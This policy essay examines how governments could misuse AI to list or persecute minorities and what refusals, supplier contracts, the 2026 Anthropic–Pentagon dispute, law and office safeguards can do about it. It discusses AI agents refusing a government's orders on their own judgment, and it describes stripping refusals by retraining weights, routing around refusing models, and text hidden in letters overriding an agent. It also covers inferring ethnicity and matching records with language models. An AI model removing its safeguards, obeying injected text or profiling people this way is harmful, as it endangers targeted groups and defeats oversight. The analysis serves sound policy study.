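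The findings of Liu and colleagues add to the opponents' case because they suggest that refusals can protect a government as easily as restrain one. But they also make it hard to believe that a model can be neutral. Every developer already decides what its models will refuse, under the laws and pressures of a particular country. Human officials have never been wholly neutral tools either. Many armies require soldiers to disobey manifestly criminal orders, and few people think this gives soldiers control of the government.

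The objection is strongest when a model's refusal depends on its assessment of a government. A model can recognize a request for the name and address of every member of a religion without judging whether the government is legitimate. It would still make mistakes, since a church mailing a newsletter needs much the same list. But if the model refuses openly, someone at the church can do the work in a few hours. This makes narrow refusals fairly safe to allow, though it also means they offer only modest protection against a government with staff to spare for the same work.

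Hall proposes training models to recognise what they are building and letting laws and contracts determine what they do about it. This would work well in a democracy worried about a rogue agency, but much less well under a government that had already rewritten the laws.

### Models that a government can change

Whether a model refuses also depends on who controls it. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can train it further. Pandey and colleagues found that tampering with the weights of open models removed nearly all their refusals. The developer can publish a stricter version but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

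A government might not even need to retrain a model to avoid refusals. Live in the Future describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated an attack on its own systems in July 2026. Commercial models blocked the investigation because the attacker's code looked malicious, so the company ran GLM 5.2 on its own computers instead. Hugging Face had a good reason to switch models, but a ministry could do the same for a much worse reason.

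Keeping the weights private gives the developer more control but does not guarantee that a model will refuse. Anthropic says that it has "helpful only" versions of its models without any safeguards, which it uses for testing, and its constitution applies only to the models it offers for general use. A government that could pressure or persuade a supplier might obtain a version that did not refuse. Hall accepts this limit, writing in Free Systems that the head of an AI company or a powerful official "will always be able to get around any guardrails" in a model, and that restraining such people requires rules outside the model.

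## Who can set limits on a government's use of AI: suppliers, contracts and law

Suppliers can write limits on a government's use of AI into their contracts, and legislators can write them into law. In 2026 Anthropic tried to keep two such limits in its terms for the American military. The government responded by barring the company from military work, and the resulting lawsuits have become the main test of how much a supplier can demand.

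### "Any lawful use"

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its public ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department did not treat these terms as a security risk at the time. While the terms were in force, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

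In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform for military staff, and the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this general policy with a memo requiring "any lawful use" language in all the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

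On 24 February Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept. If the company refused, Hegseth said, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, later pointed out that using the Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation would treat it as a danger to national security.

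Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two procurement laws. The next day the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### Two courts, two answers

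Anthropic sued in two courts because Congress had assigned cases under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington. In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled most of them unlawful on 27 August. The law before Lin concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin held that the law was aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it.

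The Washington court refused in April to suspend the other designation, and on 25 September upheld it by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 law with a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held that this requires no bad motive, since the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was about deceptive acts and did not reach a contractor that openly enforced its own terms.

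On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

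For now, the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business, including sales to civilian agencies, though the government was likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

The courts disagree less than these results suggest. Lin accepted that the department may choose whichever supplier it likes, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch to another. The dispute is over whether the government may also punish a supplier it drops. Even if Anthropic wins every appeal, suppliers will gain a right to withdraw without being blacklisted, but not a right to control how the government uses another company's model.

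The September ruling may matter more for the refusals that developers train into their models. Anthropic had told the court that it has no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever. A cautious supplier would notice that, by this reasoning, training a model to refuse to compile a list of a religious minority might also count as a supply-chain risk, although the court was not considering such a case.

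### Who should decide

The government's best argument is about accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations." A different company could use such a veto for much worse ends, such as forbidding the tax office to use its model to investigate the company's owners.

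The limits also raise a practical worry, because no army could depend on calling its supplier for permission during a battle. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. The September majority took this kind of risk seriously. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes its concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a weaker argument for excluding one company, because the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude is no riskier than any other model of this kind.

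The Pentagon also said that it had no interest in the mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal. Anthropic replied in an email to the department that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address." American agencies can, for instance, buy people's location records from commercial data brokers, often without a warrant. This was less threatening when no agency had the staff to study everyone's movements. Similarly, searching millions of personal files was too expensive before AI models could read them, and no legislature decided that officials should be able to do it.

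The other problem with "any lawful use" is that a government may be able to change the laws that restrain it. For example, after Congress suspended census confidentiality in March 1942, a contract permitting any lawful use would have allowed the release of names.

The government's case seems strong for military operations abroad, where a supplier knows little and delay can kill people. It is weaker for surveillance at home, because it relies on voters, journalists and opposition politicians to hold the government accountable, and the government could watch those same people. But Anthropic's exception on surveillance covered only Americans, so it would not have protected a group like the Rohingya or the Palestinians. The terms Anthropic was willing to sign also had no separate exception for persecution.

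### What suppliers can see and stop

A limit in a contract is worth little if the supplier can't tell when the customer breaks it. Once Claude was running on the military's closed networks, Anthropic could not read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. A monitor in the military version gave prompts a risk score, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore described Anthropic's usage policy as purely contractual.

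One episode shows how little Anthropic knew about the use of its model. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, Anthropic reportedly raised concerns with Palantir, a military contractor, about the part Anthropic's technology had played. Michael cited this as a reason to distrust Anthropic. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that he had no objection to the use. Still, a supplier that has to ask a contractor what its model did would struggle to detect secret surveillance.

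OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, in an agreement that referred to existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March, after criticism, it added a term against intentionally using its system for the domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said it would supply models only through the cloud, run its own safety filters and involve security-cleared staff.

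Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's employees. OpenAI was a rival that had just taken his customer, so his judgement should be discounted somewhat. His criticism is fair where OpenAI's limits only repeat the law, since those limits will change if the law changes. But if OpenAI controls the filters, it can detect and block some uses that Anthropic could never have seen. Outsiders can't easily check how well this works on a classified network.

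In May 2025 Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people, but admitted that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers. In August the Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft then checked its own business records, without opening the customer's files, and found evidence supporting parts of the report. On 25 September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the recordings by then. The surveillance therefore probably continued without Microsoft.

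Suppliers can see the most about how their AI is used when people use ordinary accounts on the supplier's own servers. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system to compare travel bookings with police records and warn of Uyghurs considered high-risk. OpenAI could read the request and close the account, but it could not stop the user from taking the same plan to a model running on a private computer.

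| Supplier and customer | What the supplier could see | What it could stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, US military networks | Neither prompts nor uses | Only the supply of new versions |
| OpenAI, US classified cloud | Some uses, if its filters work as described | Requests that its filters block |
| Microsoft, Israeli intelligence unit | Billing and account records | Its own storage and AI services |
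| OpenAI, ChatGPT accounts | Full conversations | The account |

Dehomag's customers in Nazi Germany needed a steady supply of its punch cards, but a ministry with a copy of a model on its own computers needs no further deliveries. It may want the next version, but the old one will keep reading files as well as before.

Competition weakens suppliers further. Hegseth told Anthropic that other companies had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI's agreement showed how fast one supplier could replace another. A limit shared by all the leading suppliers would be harder to get round. Some employees of OpenAI and Google seem to want one, since they filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But Henderson warned that, under the September ruling, any replacement would also have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. Anthropic expected the government's measures, if they stood, to cost it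 several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and few companies could risk that much over a contract term.

### What AI law covers

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest in banning particular uses. Since February 2025 it has prohibited rating people over time by their behaviour or personal traits (social scoring) where the score leads to unjustified treatment or to harm in an unrelated part of their lives. It also prohibits using biometric data, such as face images, to work out someone's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation.

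The ban on biometric sorting covers a camera system used to infer religion from faces, but not a language model used to infer it from surnames, letters and requests for leave, because none of these is biometric data. The GDPR's rules on sensitive data would apply to the language model, along with their exceptions.

For other sensitive uses, such as assessing asylum claims or welfare benefits, the Act requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027. They would help to prevent something like the Dutch childcare benefits affair. They are less relevant to a government that is harming people on purpose, because it would appoint the overseers.

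The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. This is a serious gap, because governments that persecute a minority usually call that minority a security threat, as China does with the Uyghurs and the American army did with Japanese Americans. The EU's Court of Justice has held in surveillance cases that a government can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security. European judges could therefore reject a false national-security claim, but the ruling would only have an effect if the government obeyed it.

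The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that ratify it must keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention bans no particular system and does not cover national defence. Members need not apply it to national-security activities, although those activities must still comply with international human-rights law. Members report to one another, and the convention has no court of its own.

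In the United States, the main rules for civilian agencies' use of AI come from an April 2025 memo by the White House budget office. If an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety, the agency must test the system, assess its impact, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive these requirements, and the memo does not cover national-security systems. It replaced a memo that the Biden administration had issued a year earlier. A president can rewrite these rules without a vote in Congress, which would be needed to weaken the Privacy Act.

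### When the law permits the persecution

All these rules rely on the law to protect the people at risk, and in most of the historical cases it did not. The Nazi government issued laws and decrees that forced Jews to wear the yellow star and confiscated their property. South Africa's Parliament passed the Population Registration Act. American courts upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. A contract that allowed any lawful use would have let these governments use a supplier's model for nearly all of this work.

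Murder remained a crime in Nazi Germany, and the government never published a law authorising it to kill Jews or psychiatric patients. In 1940 Lothar Kreyssig, a judge responsible for people under guardianship in Brandenburg, realised that the state was killing patients. He accused a senior Nazi official of murder and forbade hospitals to transfer his wards without his consent. The justice minister showed him Hitler's signed authorisation. Kreyssig replied that a letter from Hitler was not law, and the ministry made him retire.

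In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents should behave somewhat as Kreyssig did, serving their users loyally but refusing to break the law, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. Agents would follow a broad set of existing laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Earlier scholars had mostly imagined translating a few rules into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary because models can read statutes and reason about them.

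This proposal addresses the Pentagon's main objection to Anthropic, because the limits would come from legislatures and courts. It could also work faster than a lawsuit. A court ruled against the new American citizenship check more than a year after its launch, but a law-following agent might have declined to connect the databases.

But the government's lawyers maintained that the citizenship check was legal, so someone would have to decide whose interpretation of the law the agent followed. An order that Trump signed in February 2025 makes the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law binding on executive branch employees. If the same rule applied to AI agents, they would follow the interpretation of the people they were supposed to restrain. If they relied on their own, they would sometimes be wrong, and even judges reached opposite results on very similar questions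 in the two Anthropic rulings.

Unjust laws are a harder problem for the proposal. In early 1942, a law-following agent at the Census Bureau could have refused to release names only for the few weeks until Congress changed the law, after which it would have had no legal ground to refuse. An agent in a German hospital might have agreed with Kreyssig that the killings were illegal but seen nothing illegal in filling out the patients' registration forms.

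The proposal sets a minimum, which is part of the answer. Developers could make an agent refuse some legal orders as well as illegal ones, such as an order to list the members of a religion. But those extra refusals would again be a private company's choice, which would reopen the argument over who should decide.

The rules an AI agent must follow could also include international criminal law. The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal defined crimes against humanity as crimes whether or not they violated the law of the country where they took place. This would give an agent a legal reason to refuse even after a parliament had legalised the persecution. But an agent asked to sort a list of residents would have to recognise the crime long before any court had, and usually from much less evidence. The International Court of Justice ruled on Myanmar's treatment of the Rohingya nine years after the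 mass expulsions of 2017.

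## Technical and organisational safeguards for AI in state administration

Technical and organisational safeguards are meant to make it hard for an office to compile a list of the members of a minority, or at least hard to do so in secret. Laws and contracts can forbid such a list, but they do not physically stop an official who has the files and is willing to break the rules. The safeguards work best against a single dishonest official. They are much less effective against a government, which can usually order the office to change them.

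### Six systems in six countries

Sania and colleagues made one of the few comparisons of how such systems go wrong under different kinds of government. They followed six systems through ten stages: the original idea, public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, launch, oversight, built-in safeguards and current state. The systems were Lavender in Gaza, the Xinjiang police platform, Moscow's Sfera, Amsterdam's Smart Check, the American company Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities, and the facial-recognition vans of 13 British police forces.

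The researchers worked from public sources such as audits, procurement notices and press investigations. They looked for features that helped authorities coerce people, avoid accountability or single out minorities.

| Feature | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Joining many databases | Flock's cameras connect to national police files, some of them reportedly out of date |
| Reusing administrative records | Sfera draws on passport and public-service databases |
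| Weak review | Flock's users must give a reason for each search, but often give a vague one |
| Encoding group traits | Some cameras that feed the Xinjiang platform run software for detecting Uyghurs |
| Gaps in the law | Russia's 2022 limits on handling biometric data exempt the police and security services |

Sania and colleagues found these features in both democracies and autocracies, though they had expected large differences. Because they studied only one system per country, they could not separate the effect of the type of government from the effect of the system's purpose. Some differences seem to follow the type of government. Smart Check was the only system that officials formally dismantled, and only Smart Check and the British vans had well-documented outside tests. Features that make misuse easy may be common everywhere, with democracies better at noticing the misuse.

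Flock also shows that spreading data among many owners is not enough to protect it. Businesses and homeowners' associations own the data from their cameras, but informal sharing with police has let federal agencies get round state laws, and nobody has the authority to shut down the whole network.

Sania and colleagues advise developers to assume that governments will repurpose their systems, and to build protections into the software because users ignore rules. They advise policymakers to demand more disclosure, restrict data sharing between agencies and set explicit limits on how long they keep data. They also want pass marks fixed before a trial begins, which makes it easier for officials to cancel a failed system without embarrassment, as Amsterdam did.

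This advice is sensible, but the study did not test it. The researchers looked for features that enable misuse and left those that prevent it to later work. They also relied on English-language information about systems that are partly secret. Judging the safeguards therefore requires examining how each one works and where it would fail.

### Leaving out a field that a model can guess

If an office does not record religion or ethnicity, its files have no field for sorting people by either, but a general-purpose model can guess many people's religion or ethnicity from their names alone.

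In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) tested 35 models on voters in four American states. Each model assigned voters a racial category based on their full name and county, and Dasanaike compared the answers with the voters' own statements. Gemini 3.0 Flash was right for 83.8 percent of a Florida sample with equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. The best version of an older statistical method, which uses census tables of names and local population figures, was right for 78.0 percent.

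That is a modest improvement for the United States, where the older method already worked fairly well. The change is bigger in countries without such tables, where the results depended heavily on how distinctive a group's names were.

| People | Groups to choose from | Gemini 3.0 Flash was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lebanese voters | Seven religious sects | 66.5% |
| Armenian Orthodox voters among them | | 97.2% |
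| Greek Catholic voters among them | | 34.2% |
| Landowners in Bihar, India | Four caste categories | 75.3% |
| Village heads in Rajasthan, India | Four caste categories | 57.7% |

Leaving sect off a Lebanese form would do little to protect Armenians, but it would still protect many Greek Catholics. In an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), Dasanaike notes that inferring ethnicity with a language model also works around laws like France's, which prohibit collecting ethnic data. Dasanaike means this as a benefit for researchers, but a hostile ministry would benefit in the same way.

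Letters and case notes add more clues about a person. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a comment that mentions traffic near the "Industrial Area roundabout", a mall that was crowded before Maghrib (the Muslim sunset prayer), and the price of karak tea. The writer never names a country, but the details point to Qatar. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that even simple classifiers can detect traits such as country of origin in Reddit comments more accurately than a naive guess. Letters to a benefits office are probably more revealing than these online posts, because people write them about their families, health and homes.

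A developer could train its model to refuse to guess a person's ethnicity, but 30 of the 35 models Dasanaike tested cannot have refused often, because they beat the simpler version of the statistical method in all four states. Dasanaike also used about 1,200 of Gemini's answers to train a model small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, which raised the small model's accuracy on American names from 7.3 to 75.7 percent.

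Anyone who copies the names out of an office can guess people's religion from them elsewhere, where the office's controls and the supplier's refusals do not apply. The office should therefore guard its full list of names and addresses almost as carefully as it would a column for religion. Leaving that column out still helps, because guesses are less accurate than records, but it is no longer enough.

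### Separate databases and limited agents

Keeping tax, health and benefit records in separate databases makes it harder to assemble a full profile of a person, as long as nobody can query all of them and the records are hard to match. Matching them has become easier. Dasanaike describes a program that runs on freely available models and can search a million records for matches to 1,000 people in about ten minutes on one graphics processor. It can match names written in Arabic or Russian to their English forms, which older software mostly could not. On clean American voter records, however, the older software was already nearly perfect.

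Removing names from files does little to protect people if the files contain free text. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) used LLMs to match pseudonymous online profiles by what people had written. In the best result, the LLMs found 68 percent of the true matches, and 90 percent of the matches they proposed were correct, while the best older method found almost none of the true matches.

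Much therefore depends on what an AI agent may do with the databases it can reach. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides an agent's authority into the data it may read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Ordinary access control covers only the data. An AI agent handling benefits might have to read a letter that mentions a mosque in order to check someone's rent. It does not need to record the person's religion, search everyone's letters for the word "mosque" or export a table of the results.

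An office can enforce limits on what an AI agent may search for or infer, either in the instructions it gives the model or in the database itself. Instructions are weaker, because an administrator can delete them and text hidden in an applicant's letter might override them. If the database releases only one file at a time, the agent cannot search them all at once, however someone words the request. Limits on inference are the hardest to enforce, because an official who may not ask for a list of Muslims can ask for a list of everyone who requested leave at Eid.

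The system can also require an open case and a stated purpose for access to a file. When a caseworker receives an application, the system issues a temporary permission for that person's file, and the permission expires when the case closes. This prevents browsing and makes bulk searches slow. With a limit of 40 files a day, one account would need 10,000 working days to read 400,000 files. But a dishonest caseworker can open false cases, and a ministry can declare an "eligibility review" that opens a case for every file and supplies the purpose.

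### Logs that an outside body reads

An ordinary log records who opened which file, but an administrator can often edit it afterwards. A tamper-evident log gives each entry a short code, calculated from the entry's contents and the code before it. If someone changes an old entry, the codes for that entry and every later one no longer match. An outside body that receives the latest code every hour can then detect any change to earlier entries without holding a copy of the log.

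For a general-purpose model, the log should include the instruction, the files the model read, the tools it used and its output. The instruction may be the most useful part, because an official can type "routine check" as the reason, as many of Flock's users do, but has to tell the model what to look for. A model could also help the outside body read millions of log entries.

The codes do not show when the system has failed to write an entry, so whoever runs the database must not be able to switch off logging. The log itself is also a sensitive record of the people whom officials looked up. More fundamentally, logging deters only people who fear exposure, so it would not deter a minister who had announced the list in a speech, though logging could still give the people on the list some warning.

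### Human sign-off

Human sign-off is the safeguard governments promise most readily. The usual objection is that reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and disregard contrary evidence. Researchers have documented this bias in aviation and medicine, but the evidence about officials is more mixed.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, 904 ordinary citizens followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not do this, perhaps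 because the childcare benefits scandal had recently made them more alert to discrimination.

This is good evidence that Dutch officials do not defer to machines more than to human experts. They may still defer too much to advice of any kind, and their alertness after the scandal may also fade.

Judges do not seem to rely heavily on risk scores either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, finds that the scores have at most a very modest effect, and cites evidence that their influence fell over time. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the American military academy were much less likely than the general public to change their answers after receiving advice, possibly because of their training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

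In a European Commission experiment, professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one (EU Policy Lab, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*, 2025). Many put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An official could likewise put a ministry's interests first, even without automation bias.

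In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to estimate whether a woman who has reported violence is in danger. They can overrule its score but accept it about 95 percent of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). In 55 of the 98 killings examined in a judicial review, the system had scored the woman as being at negligible or low risk. These figures are alarming but do not prove that the police were careless. Police would be right to accept 95 percent of the scores if that many were accurate. And if most women receive low scores, many of those killed will have had low scores even if the system is useful for predicting danger.

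The design of a form can also push officials towards accepting a tool's recommendations. The British Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend people for immigration enforcement and other decisions. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The Home Office told the ICO, the British data-protection regulator, that staff are encouraged to reject unsuitable recommendations and have no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Even if both accounts are accurate, a busy official would still have a reason to accept, because only a rejection requires an explanation.

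*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for review that is mainly a formality. It proposes testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to disagree. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often reviewers reject outputs, why, and how long they take, but warns that a high rejection rate does not necessarily mean good oversight. An office can test review more directly by adding wrong recommendations to the queue. If reviewers catch ten out of 50, they are catching about a fifth of errors of that kind.

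Review also does not protect people from outputs that no reviewer sees, as *Beyond accuracy* (2026) notes about AI in public services. An office might require approval for every decision to stop a benefit but not for internal searches, which someone would use to compile a list of people.

Sign-off is designed to catch mistakes, but a ministry that wants a list of a minority would not consider an accurate one a mistake. Sign-off can stop such a list only if the reviewer has the authority to reject its purpose and is willing to use that authority.

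### Deleting records and dividing control

Deleting old records protects people the state no longer needs information about. Suppose a benefits office has 400,000 current claimants and closes 100,000 cases a year. It holds 1.9 million files in total if it keeps closed files for 15 years, but 600,000 if it keeps them for two. If a minority makes up 2 percent of the people in the files, the shorter limit reduces the number of its members on record from 38,000 to 12,000. The older files would often have outdated addresses but would usually still have correct names and family details.

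Retention limits matter more now that officials can use a model to read an old archive with little effort. Deletion must also cover backups, search indexes, the agent's saved notes and any model trained on the files. It cannot remove copies that other ministries have already taken.

An office that keeps its records encrypted can make them all unreadable in an emergency by destroying every copy of the key, which takes seconds. But if officials do this too early, they may leave hundreds of thousands of people without their benefits, and if they wait until they are certain it is necessary, a new government may already control the building. An emergency plan would have to specify who makes the decision and what event permits it.

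Splitting approval between institutions makes it harder for one person to release the data. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this by dividing a key into shares. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each institution receives a different point on the line. Any two institutions can combine their points to draw the line and find the key, but one institution can't find it alone because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Using a curve instead of a line can raise the number of institutions required to three or more.

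Splitting a key into shares is mathematically sound, but the protection depends on the independence of the people who hold them. A data-protection authority adds little protection if the minister can dismiss its head at will. Split approval is more practical for bulk exports and changes to the AI agent's permissions than for routine cases, because an office that opens files all day needs a working key all day.

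An independent institution could also have the power to switch off a government system. Proposals so far mostly concern private companies. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Sharma describes, would give the executive more control by letting the US homeland security secretary shut down certain private AI models in an emergency.

### A benefits office receives an order

Suppose the office with 400,000 current claimants has 600 caseworkers and an AI agent that reads applications and drafts decisions. The office records neither religion nor ethnicity, deletes closed files after two years, and has all the other safeguards. Some years later, it receives an order from the ministry for a list of the 8,000 claimants who belong to a particular minority. The sender might be an adviser acting without authority, a lawful government with a new policy, or a government that has captured the courts.

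| Safeguard | Rogue adviser | Lawful government | Captured courts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No field for the group | Forces a search of every file | Adds errors to the list | Adds errors until claimants must declare their group |
| Separate databases, limited agent | Stops the bulk search | Holds until the office changes the settings | Fails once loyal staff change the settings |
| Access tied to a case | Allows 40 files a day | A new review covers everyone | A new review covers everyone |
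| Outside log | Exposes the search | Makes the order known | The government picks who reads it |
| Human sign-off | Fails if the caseworker is willing | Mostly corrects the list | Mostly corrects the list |
| Deletion | Protects former claimants | Protects former claimants | Protects former claimants if it happened in time |
| Split approval | Stops a bulk export | Delays the list until a court rules | Domestic institutions approve |

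The adviser finds a caseworker willing to help. The agent cannot search across files, and the caseworker has no open case for most files. The caseworker might invent cases and collect a few dozen names before the outside body notices. That could be disastrous for those people if the adviser passes their names to a violent group, but the safeguards have prevented a list of thousands. The main remaining danger is a database administrator who can copy everything, so the split key matters most there.

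The lawful government can have the agent's permissions changed through the proper procedure. If the records have no field for membership of the minority, the agent has to guess who belongs to it. If it finds 80 percent of the members and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else, it produces 14,240 names, of which 6,400 are right. If the ministry then asks its 600 caseworkers to check the names, each needs about four hours at ten minutes a file, and careful checking would make the list more accurate and therefore more dangerous to the minority.

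Requiring an independent authority to approve any change to the agent's permissions helps most in this case. The American citizenship check ran for 13 months before a judge ruled against it. If that approval is required first, the argument in court can take place before the list exists. The government might still win, and sometimes it should, for example when it wants the list to repay members of a minority whom the office had underpaid for years. A safeguard that delays the order and makes it public therefore suits a working democracy better than one that makes every such list impossible.

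Once the government controls the courts, the approvals and the log offer little protection. The model might still refuse, but the ministry could replace it. The split key might then be the last obstacle to a bulk export, because one share is held abroad. The ministry could avoid a bulk export by running the agent through all 600 caseworkers' accounts. At 40 files per account a day, the agent would get through the current claimants in 17 working days.

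The government could also require claimants to declare their group in order to keep receiving money. Most would probably answer, because they depend on the payments. This would defeat every safeguard for current claimants. The 26,000 members of the minority whose old files the office had deleted would remain off this list, though other ministries might have records of them. Deleting files before such a government takes power therefore protects people more than any approval rule the government can rewrite.

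### What the safeguards cost

In a busy office, a second approval that takes only a few minutes can delay applications by much longer. In a simple model of a queue, one official handles applications that arrive at random, and the average wait is the time per application multiplied by *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of time the official is busy. If an application takes 30 minutes and the official is busy 90 percent of the time, the wait is 4.5 working hours. Adding three minutes to each application makes the official busy 99 percent of the time and raises the wait to about 54 hours. Hiring a tenth more staff would mostly prevent this. Without more staff, the added safeguard would make people wait longer for money they need for food or rent.

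Besides slowing work down, strict limits on AI could block uses that protect people. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial involving 4,681 cases or subjects in child protection, in which some workers received an algorithm's assessment when deciding what to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 percent, and the workers did not follow the algorithm mechanically. A rule against scoring families would have prevented that benefit, but a rule limiting the tool to open child-protection cases might well have preserved it.

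When an office limits an AI agent's access, how much more error and fraud it misses depends on what other checks it does. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on American food benefits. When AI flagged every error it could detect and staff also did ordinary reviews, 27 jurisdictions met their target for payment errors. When it flagged only 60 percent, 25 still did. With AI review alone, 21 met the target when the AI flagged every error it could detect, and 17 did when it flagged 60 percent. Payment errors are not the same as fraud, and a simulation may miss how real offices behave, but the results suggest that limiting an agent's access does less harm where people keep checking cases themselves. A more obvious drawback of keeping databases apart is that offices can miss someone claiming the same benefit in two places.

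Deleting records can also harm people. A family that needs to prove an office wrongly demanded money back may depend on a ten-year-old file, and so may investigators of official abuse. An office could give people copies of their files before deleting the originals, but many people would lose their copies.

Leaving out the ethnicity field does the most harm to research on discrimination. Researchers can use a model to guess people's ethnicity, but the errors are not random. The older American method is more likely to mistake Black and Hispanic people for white people if they live in richer areas, which makes gaps between groups look smaller than they are. Dasanaike found that language models reduced this bias for Black voters but not for Hispanic voters. Dasanaike also used a classifier trained on a model's guesses to estimate racial gaps in turnout, neighbourhood income and party registration.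 The calculated ranges contained the true gap in only five of 18 cases.

Guesses about ethnicity can thus put thousands of people in danger even when they are too inaccurate to measure discrimination reliably. This strengthens the case for having a separate institution collect ethnicity from a sample of people, and for keeping it out of the files that the office's agent can read.
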